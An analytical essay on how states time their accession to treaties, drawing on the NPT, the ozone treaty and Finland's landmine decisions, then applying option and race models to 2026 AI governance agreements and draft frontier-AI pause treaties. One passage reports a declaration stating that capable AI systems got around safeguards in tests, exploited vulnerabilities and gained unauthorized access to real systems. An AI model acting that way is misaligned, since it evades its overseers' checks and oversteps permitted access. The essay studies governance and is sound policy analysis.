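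Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for selection when comparing members of the NPT with non-members. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general readiness to join treaties, and adjusted for this. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes two of the reasons they give. The treaty provides information about what other states are doing, so cheating has worse consequences, and it affects politics inside member states.

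Their correction is sensible but incomplete, because a government can be willing to join treaties in general and still refuse the NPT. India has joined many international agreements but objected to the NPT because of China, Pakistan and the treaty's own terms. Solving the problem would require measuring how much each government wanted the bomb, which governments tend to keep secret.

Comparing members with non-members could also understate the treaty's effect, because the treaty may restrain non-members too. A state's membership may make its neighbours feel safer, or exporters may stop supplying everyone outside the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists thirteen quantitative studies with differing results and questions whether statistics can settle the matter at all. Statistics alone probably cannot, because there is only one treaty, almost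 every state has joined it, and none joined by chance.

Some states joined the NPT and pursued weapons anyway. Iraq ratified in 1969, and after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 it began a secret programme that, by Verdier's account, employed seven thousand people and escaped inspectors for nearly a decade. Libya ratified in 1975 and abandoned its secret programme only in 2003. North Korea acceded in 1985 and withdrew before its first nuclear test. Inspectors in those years had to agree the timing and scope of their visits with each government in advance, which helped states that were determined to cheat. Even so, CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Membership may also have given violators some protection. In the *Enforcement* chapter of his book, Kaplow finds that violators who belong to more of the regime's agreements are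 less likely to face costly punishment.

These cases show that joining was not always a sign of lost interest in the bomb, which limits what selection can explain. But these states joined fairly early in their pursuit of the bomb, or before it began. Among the late joiners, South Africa and Argentina fit the selection argument well, since both had decided against the bomb before they acceded.

This makes it hard to measure the value of waiting from treaty records. Studies of timing use the date of ratification, but the decision that matters may have come much earlier. Argentina counts as undecided until 1995 in such data, so a researcher could easily conclude that it took 26 years to decide. By 1995, however, inspectors had been checking its nuclear material for some time.

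### When other members make joining more or less attractive

The decision to join is easier to study for the Montreal Protocol, because governments had less to hide. The protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It opened for signature in September 1987, took effect in January 1989, and now has 198 parties, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard*.

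*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) treats ratification as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join. The net benefit of membership grows over time, so each country would join eventually even if it ignored the others. Other countries' choices make it join earlier or later.

A simplified version shows how. Suppose a country's yearly net benefit from membership in year *t* is

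*t* + *en* − 6,

where *n* is the number of other members, *e* is the effect of each one, and 6 is the cost of complying. If the others make no difference, *e* is 0 and the country joins in year 6. With four other members and an *e* of 0.5, it joins in year 4. If *e* is −0.5, it waits until year 8.

Economists call the first kind of interaction strategic complementarity. Each new member makes membership more attractive to the next, so countries may join in a rush. In the second kind, strategic substitution, each new member gives the remaining countries another reason to stay out, which is how free-riding appears in accession dates. Governments that look ahead will also consider how their choice affects the others. Under complementarity, a country may join before it is strictly worthwhile because it expects others to follow.

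Both effects are plausible for ozone. The ozone layer protects everyone, so a country could let others pay to replace CFCs. But if members refuse to trade with outsiders, each accession closes another market to the countries still outside the treaty.

Wagner used the dates on which countries ratified to work out which effect is stronger and how strong it is. He applied this method to the Montreal Protocol, European trade agreements and Germany's investment treaties, then simulated different mechanisms that could produce the interaction. Working out the effect is hard because countries that join at about the same time, as France and China did with the NPT, may be influencing one another or may all be responding to the same event.

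Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, looked for free-riding in ratifications of the Montreal Protocol and rejected it as an explanation. More recent work has turned to complementarity. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, a 2024 working paper, examines it among countries that differ from one another. If free-riding was not what kept countries out, the protocol's treatment of China and India explains much of why it was unattractive.

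### How the ozone treaty brought in China and India

Neither China nor India signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both used few CFCs per person but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators, and both argued that the rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. Their absence seriously threatened the treaty, because rising CFC use in two such large countries could have cancelled out much of what the members achieved.

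The protocol already penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and rules agreed that year required them to stop exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993. Members also planned further restrictions on products that contained CFCs. A country that wanted to export refrigerators would eventually have had to join or sell only to a shrinking group of non-members.

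Joining was also fairly easy for poorer countries, because those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could postpone the limits by ten years. This gave their governments time to see whether substitutes worked and what they cost, which was much of what they would have gained by staying out. The NPT had no similar delay, since its main promises applied in full from the first day.

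In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992, about six months before the export ban.

| Change | Effect on a country still outside |
|---|---|
| Ban on trade in CFCs with non-members | Waiting becomes more costly |
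| Ten-year grace period | Joining requires less at first |
| Fund for developing countries | Joining becomes cheaper |
| More members | Fewer trading partners remain outside |

Of the reasons for delay discussed earlier, bargaining fits China and India best. Each said what it wanted, the members offered a sum that depended on whether the two joined, and both joined within two years. The delay benefited both countries, as well as other developing countries that could draw on the same fund. It is harder to say whether the money or the trade restrictions mattered more. The money came first, but when both governments accepted it, they could see the full trade restrictions coming.

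Scientific news had less to do with China and India's decisions. By 1990 the evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone was strong and getting stronger, so further research was unlikely to show that joining had been a mistake. Under Bernanke's rule, a government has no reason to wait for research that it doesn't expect to count against joining. But China and India did not know how much the substitutes would cost or who would pay, and the fund reduced that risk without making them wait to find out.

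Nuclear exporters made similar threats to Italy, Japan and South Korea in 1974–76, but the ozone treaty's trade limits were written into its text and applied to everyone, so a government deciding in 1988 could read what would happen if it stayed out. The comparison is limited because a country can replace its CFCs and still have refrigerators, while there may be no substitute for nuclear weapons. A $240 million fund would not have changed India's view of China's arsenal.

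### Finland joins the landmine ban late, then leaves

The Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999. Finland did not join at first. It has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, and its army relied on mines to slow any invasion until reservists could mobilise.

Finland acceded to the landmine treaty on 9 January 2012, leaving Poland as the only European Union member state outside it. In 2004 the Finnish government had moved its target date from 2006 to 2012, mainly to give the armed forces time to acquire weapons to replace their mines. It did not make the decision conditional on Russia's behaviour, and it kept to the timetable after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008.

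Under the convention a new member has four years to destroy its stock. Finland destroyed more than a million mines and finished in 2015.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed Finnish opinion about defence. Finland joined NATO in April 2023. In late 2024 the chief of defence, General Janne Jaakkola, called for a discussion about bringing mines back, citing how Russia fought in Ukraine. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo announced in April 2025 that Finland would prepare to withdraw from the landmine treaty, and described Russia as a long-term danger to all of Europe. Parliament approved the withdrawal in June by 157 votes to 18. Finland notified the United Nations on 10 July 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026.

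Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine does not show that Finland was right to delay joining the landmine convention or wrong to join when it did. The invasion came ten years after Finland joined and almost 23 years after the convention took effect, so Finland would have had to wait much longer than it did to take it into account. Nobody in 2012 could have known that ten more years would be enough. In hindsight, Finland also kept its mines during the years when it needed them least.

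Four of its neighbours in the region left at about the same time, and most had joined much earlier.

| State | Became a party | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | February 2026 |

All five gave Russia as the main reason. Lithuania had joined nine years before Finland and reached the same decision in the same year, so the date of joining seems to have made little difference to whether a state stayed. All of them benefited from the right to leave. As in the earlier numerical example, joining early is less risky when a state can leave without great loss. That is true of this treaty because mines are simple weapons that a modern industry can produce again fairly quickly, though Finland still has to pay for new ones.

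Finland, which joined the convention late, had one chance to act on a serious warning before its decision became hard to reverse. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, while Finland was still destroying its mines. Finland could have left the convention with six months' notice and kept whatever mines remained. The government carried on, perhaps because it thought its new weapons were adequate, or because leaving would have embarrassed it in front of its European partners.

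A state that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal expires remains bound until the war ends, which makes such warnings more important. Finland could leave because it was at peace. Ukraine, a party since 2006, could not leave while at war, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention does not provide for suspension.

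## Agreements on AI up to December 2026 and who stayed out

In early December 2026 no treaty limiting frontier AI was open for signature, though researchers had drafted some. No state could therefore be a holdout in the way that India is from the NPT. Governments had signed declarations, founded an organisation, opened talks and made speeches. These show their positions, which are much easier to reverse than South Africa's decision to destroy its bombs.

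| Text or outcome | Date in 2026 | Legally binding? | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July | Yes, for members | No limits announced |
| Call for control of frontier AI | 21 September | No | No, but it asks for mandatory testing before release |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | No | No |
| Paris Call | 9 November | No | No, but it promises common evaluation methods |
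| US-China understanding on military decisions | 19 November | No | No, it concerns use |
| Geneva decision to write rules on autonomous weapons | 21 November | Undecided | Undecided, and only for weapons |
| UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework | 23 November | No | No, it is a request to governments |

The one treaty in the table creates an organisation, while the two declarations that ask for checks on frontier models bind nobody.

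### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but for a year no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, as Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, citing Reuters. The signatories were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries. By that count, the founders included neither the United States nor any western European country. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

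According to China, the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. That purpose does not require members to train smaller models or delay a release, so governments lose almost no freedom by joining. The option value of waiting is therefore a poor explanation for who joined. Governments probably decided based on whether they wanted a Shanghai-based body to become influential.

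On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Membership of the new organisation could matter more if it eventually writes such standards, because its members will have a say in them, much as only parties to the NPT had a say in its extension in 1995.

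### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway's prime minister heads the list of signatories, followed by Finland's president and prime minister. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission signed too. By the next day the list included 21 countries.

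The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real systems without permission. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

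Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, where governments would still have to decide what to do. The call sets no cap on AI capability. Its signatories remain free to develop AI, and they would also receive test results and incident reports if companies and governments did what it asks. A government that wanted to learn more before accepting limits had little reason not to sign.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as important absentees. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, which means many of the signatories were asking for controls on technology developed mainly elsewhere. Like the many NPT members with no nuclear industry, they would give up little. Their support is worth having, but it is weak evidence of what a country with leading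 AI companies would accept.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups.

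The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It is meant to cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the risk that people lose control of a model. They also agreed to publish all but the sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format that allows comparison.

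The signatories committed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so the promise's strictness depends on the country. A signatory whose authorities set no standards has little to comply with. The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the declaration has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

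A government's absence from either list of signatories can mean little. Five of the six governments that signed in Paris had also signed the September call. The other fifteen countries from the September launch, including Germany, Singapore and Spain, were not on the Paris list on 9 November. Germany's absence is weak evidence that it had turned against testing frontier models in seven weeks. France's absence in September is also weak evidence of opposition, especially as the Paris declaration counts the September call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it. Both texts remained open to new signatories.

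### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Donald Trump received Xi in Washington on 25 September. That night the White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments would call AI "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, and hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. They would also set up a communication channel for incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

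Accounts differ on how much the two sides had settled. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments", and the two sides had agreed only to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. The fact sheet is better evidence of what the American government considered agreed, but both accounts could be true if the two governments had accepted a channel in principle and not yet designed it. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

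Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varies in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The narrower wording seems to leave out a drone that selects a single target by itself.

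Xinhua, China's state news agency, did not mention this agreement in its report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong for Guangming Online, 2026). According to the report, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any specific safety mechanism either.

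The understanding on military decisions therefore rests on the word of one American official. It is plausible, because it fits Xi's public statements on human control, and an official summary may leave things out for many reasons. But until Beijing confirms it, nobody outside the two governments can know whether China accepts the broad version, the narrow one or neither. The claim in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has even less support, since neither Reuters nor Xinhua reported any such guardrails.

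Disputes over chips and export controls were still open when Trump and Xi parted in Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

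### Autonomous weapons and the UN's one-year target

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

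These talks may produce the first restraint treaty on a use of AI. It would apply only to weapons, so a government could accept it in full and still train general-purpose models of any capability.

Two days later Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). No government has to act on the request. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it for almost all of the one-year period.

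### Is anyone waiting?

The best evidence that a government is waiting to learn more before joining would be an internal paper like the 1974 note from Italy's defence staff. Governments still keep their internal papers on AI secret, so only their public reasons are available, and those may be partly tactical, as India's were in 1968.

The United States has stated its position most clearly. At the APEC summit, Trump described the technology as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management, and said his government would not allow regulation to control or stifle it. News agencies differ on what kind of regulation he said he opposed. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik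 "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist regulation" instead. Either phrase would cover a treaty limiting frontier AI, but the first would also cover strict American laws, while the second is aimed at international rules.

Trump rejected limits on AI development rather than asking for more time. He did not say that better evidence, reliable verification or a Chinese concession would change his mind, and in September he had said that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. His position has not prevented narrower cooperation with China on incidents and military decisions, which does not restrict what American companies can build.

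Bessent's second reason was that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. A government that reasons this way might accept limits if China accepted them too and inspectors could verify compliance. Bessent made no such offer. He thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips and the systems around them, and a state that believes it is well ahead has less to gain from limits on both sides.

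The American proposal in Geneva comes closest to an open request for delay, since it would have taken five years instead of two. But it would have produced only a nonbinding agreement.

China's public position is almost the reverse. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, supports shared rules and standards, and has asked the United States to coordinate with China on security risks. China has also founded an organisation for AI governance. But China did not propose slowing frontier model development in any of these statements. Prokerala reports that at the APEC summit Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries.

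China may be missing from the September and Paris lists because its government preferred its own organisation, objected to part of the text, or was not invited. Its absence therefore does not show that it is waiting, or that it rejects what the signatories want. China openly attacked the NPT in the 1960s and 1970s, so its position then was clear. On AI, it endorses the general aim of control, but no treaty has yet tested whether it would accept verified limits on its own companies.

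The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the September call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. On 12 November Britain and Norway, which was a leader of the September call, published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which includes cooperation on AI security and international governance. Britain does not reject the call's aim. Burnham may have thought that a broker should not sign a text that the United States and China had not signed, but there is no direct evidence of that.

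Japan and India are harder to classify. As G7 chair in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima process, which the Paris declaration cites among the earlier efforts it builds on, so Japan is unlikely to oppose international work on AI safety as such. Unlike the NPT, the September call would not have barred India from building anything, so India's long refusal to join the NPT gives little reason to expect a similar refusal here.

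## When states would join an agreement limiting frontier AI

Which states would join a treaty limiting frontier AI, and when, depends on its terms. The most useful text to test is the fifteen-article draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States and want to stop work on AI far beyond human ability until people know how to control it. They do not expect governments to adopt the draft soon.

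### What the draft treaty would require

The draft limits training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities, and measures it by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The ceiling was already below the frontier in 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would be subject to inspection. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and AI chips.

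The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. Only the council could amend the agreement. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations. Most states would therefore not gain a vote by joining early, whereas states that joined the NPT before its 1995 conference did.

Non-members would be treated more harshly than under the NPT, which let its members sell them safeguarded nuclear goods. Members of the AI agreement would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft leaves one gap, because companies in a non-member state could still rent monitored chips located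 in a member state.

A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face the same forcible measures.

### How the limits would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when members should relax limits on frontier AI. A government deciding whether to join would want to know this because it determines how long its commitment would last. Finke surveyed earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave.

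In the table, Finke grades seven possible arrangements on how well each would track the real danger, how easily members could verify it, and how much freedom it would leave them.

| Arrangement | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Leaves states free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provision for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
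| No recent harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Members set the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Progress in safety does best on the first test, which Finke considers the most important, but nobody knows how to define sufficient progress. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.

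Members could also leave on four months' notice. Finke wants to reassure members that might need to leave because a state outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and started building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to leave when the rival's data centre was ready. The twelve-month rule of Scher and colleagues, which is meant to protect the members that stay, would bind it for another eight months. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

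### Applying the option model to AI

In the earlier numerical example, a state gained 50 by joining at once and 53 by waiting, because waiting let it learn in time whether the banned technology was worth having. AI changes several assumptions behind those figures.

New evidence about what AI can do appears every few months, which favours a short delay. Evidence about whether people can control much more capable systems comes more slowly, and Scher and colleagues think a solution could take decades. In the example, waiting is worth 53 if the government gets its answer in time and 35 if it does not, so it should wait only if it is at least 83 per cent sure of getting the answer in time. A government might reasonably be that confident of learning within two years how much AI adds to its economy, but hardly of learning whether superintelligence is safe.

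A state can leave a nuclear programme half-finished for years and still have most of what it needs, but an AI programme soon falls behind if it stops. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the option of building frontier AI, a state must therefore continue developing AI, which is expensive for a country without successful AI companies but may be profitable for a country with them. If staying outside the treaty earned the state 5 instead of costing it 5, waiting would be worth 63.

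The two proposals have very different exit terms. In the example, joining is worth 62 if a member can leave at a loss of 20 and then build, and Finke's short notice period comes close to allowing this. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member that left would lose its chips and could not build, so joining is worth only 50. But under this draft, a state that depends on imported chips could not build outside the agreement either. It would end up joining late whatever it learned, so waiting would be worth only 35, which gives it a reason to join early. A state that makes its own chips would not have this reason.

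Late members would get no grace period and no fund like the one that brought China and India into the ozone treaty. In the example, waiting would no longer be worthwhile if late membership were worth less than about 36 instead of 40. However, Scher and colleagues expect the council might admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development", which gives such states a reason to hold out for a seat.

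The draft also, in effect, sets a cut-off date. Members could keep and use any model trained before the agreement entered into force, and would face limits only on training it further. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues point out that developers had released many of them openly, so no government could recall them. But the rule would reward a company that finished its largest training run the week before the agreement took effect. The NPT's negotiators avoided this problem by choosing a cut-off date that had already passed.

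A capability threshold would be worse if it gave lasting privileges to states that had crossed it. Suppose a state that crossed the threshold before joining could keep its best models, and this raised the value of late membership from 40 to 60. Waiting would then be worth 67. States near the threshold would hurry to cross it, so the negotiations would speed up the development they were meant to limit. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by setting the cutoff date in the past and restricting the use of models trained after it.

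### When delay can cause lasting harm

In the numerical example, joining is hard to reverse. Developing AI may also be hard to reverse, so the option argument does not necessarily favour staying out. A government can join a pause with a workable exit and still develop the technology later, but it may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to delay a pause. Once a model can cause catastrophic harm, or can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Chips would have spread further, and governments might have built secret data centres. Better training methods would also let smaller computers do the same work. If these methods improved threefold each year, an agreement that started two years later would need to monitor clusters one-ninth the size for the same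 assurance, so the draft's limit of 16 chips would fall to about two. In 2025, when they made these arguments, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not yet contribute much to building superintelligence. A government considering the draft now would have to check whether that is still true.

The numerical example can include this danger. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, ten times the most its own programme could be worth, and every other state would be harmed too. Leaving the catastrophe aside, waiting is worth 3 more than joining. If waiting raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points, the added expected loss exceeds 3 and joining is better.

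If all the added risk comes from the state's own programme, and that programme has a 1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, waiting adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk, because the state goes on to build in three cases out of ten. At any higher risk the state should join now. Between 1 and 6 per cent, a state that had waited would still build if the programme proved valuable, because it would gain 60 more than by joining and face an expected loss of less than 60. It would give up the programme in every case only if the risk were above 6 per cent. A government can therefore have good reason to bind itself before building looks worth the risk.

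A state's choice to join or delay depends on how much risk its delay adds. A country with no frontier programme adds almost none, so even the prospect of an enormous shared loss hardly affects its choice. The leading state may add much more, but it also has the most to give up by joining.

### Why a later pause may be worth less

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how the benefit of a pause depends on when it starts. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to the first that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later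 danger.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard. A hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75 per cent corresponds to a hazard of about 1.386. If a pause leaves the later path of development unchanged, each month of it saves

*mA* − *w*,

where *A* is the hazard still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month's safety research removes, and *w* is the monthly hazard from the models already in use. At the start the saving is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later, less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce, and the existing models are more dangerous to live with. From month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good. If the developer moves its research computers to safety work during the pause, the first month saves 0.255 and pausing helps until month 16.7.

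These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. With a risk of 10 per cent and the same productivity, the first month would save only about 0.009, but pausing would still become harmful on the same date.

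A later pause can be better than an immediate one. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final AI models, the best time to begin a twelve-month pause is month 9.2. A pause beginning then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. Either assumption alone barely changes the best date. The model starts when AI already automates software engineering, so its results don't cover pauses several years earlier, which might be better still.

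The nuclear treaty became more attractive to some states as others joined. An AI pause might become less useful while a government waits to join, even if membership grows. For that government, the falling benefit would have the same effect as worse terms for late members.

### When two rivals would both pause

So far the example has treated other states' choices as fixed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that choose at the same time whether to pause or to race for superintelligence. Four quantities determine the result:

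- the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against a safe victory worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes a lead or a burst of speed a less reliable way to win.

A state that pauses is completely safe if it wins. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both states. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers but acknowledge that it is very uncertain.

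Let *s* be the 85 per cent chance that a racing winner stays in control, and *q* the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *Wq*(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1, with *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*.

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

*C* ≥ *sWq*(e^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything.

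| Uncertainty | Chance of winning by racing against a pausing rival | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 0.1 | 82% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *σ* = 0.2 | 68% | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Four outcomes are possible. In "Preemption", both states race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. "Subversion" can occur only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its best chance of overtaking.

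Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier. If losing control is five times as bad as winning is good, and uncertainty (*σ*) is 0.1, two equal states will each pause only if they trust the other to do the same. When *σ* is 0.2, each will pause whatever the other does, because racing is just as dangerous but less likely to bring victory.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence, mostly from 2023 to 2025, includes open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. It shows that concern spread, but not that either leading government now fears losing control of AI more than losing the race. President Trump's opposition to limits on AI development suggests that the US government does not.

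### Two kinds of uncertainty

Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty favours a pause, while option theory implies that uncertainty favours waiting before joining a pause. Both can be true because they concern different unknowns.

In the two-state model, the states do not know who would win a race. They choose once and learn nothing before choosing, so the uncertainty only makes racing less attractive. In the option model, a state delays joining because it expects to learn how valuable the technology is.

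A government might doubt that its companies would win a race to build frontier AI and also expect to learn within a year whether a rival would accept inspections. The doubt would make it less willing to race, but the prospect of learning more would make it less willing to sign an agreement now. It could pause development informally while negotiating, or join an agreement that has an early review and a practical way to withdraw.

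### What to expect from four kinds of state

States without frontier AI programmes would probably make up most of the early members, as states without nuclear programmes did in the NPT. Research limits would hardly affect them, and membership would let them buy large numbers of chips. They would be unlikely to join before the United States and China, since an agreement without those two would do little for their safety. Once those two had joined, most of the others could follow within a few years. Some would free-ride if outsiders could still rent all the computing power they wanted. Widespread delay among these states would be a sign that membership offered them too little.

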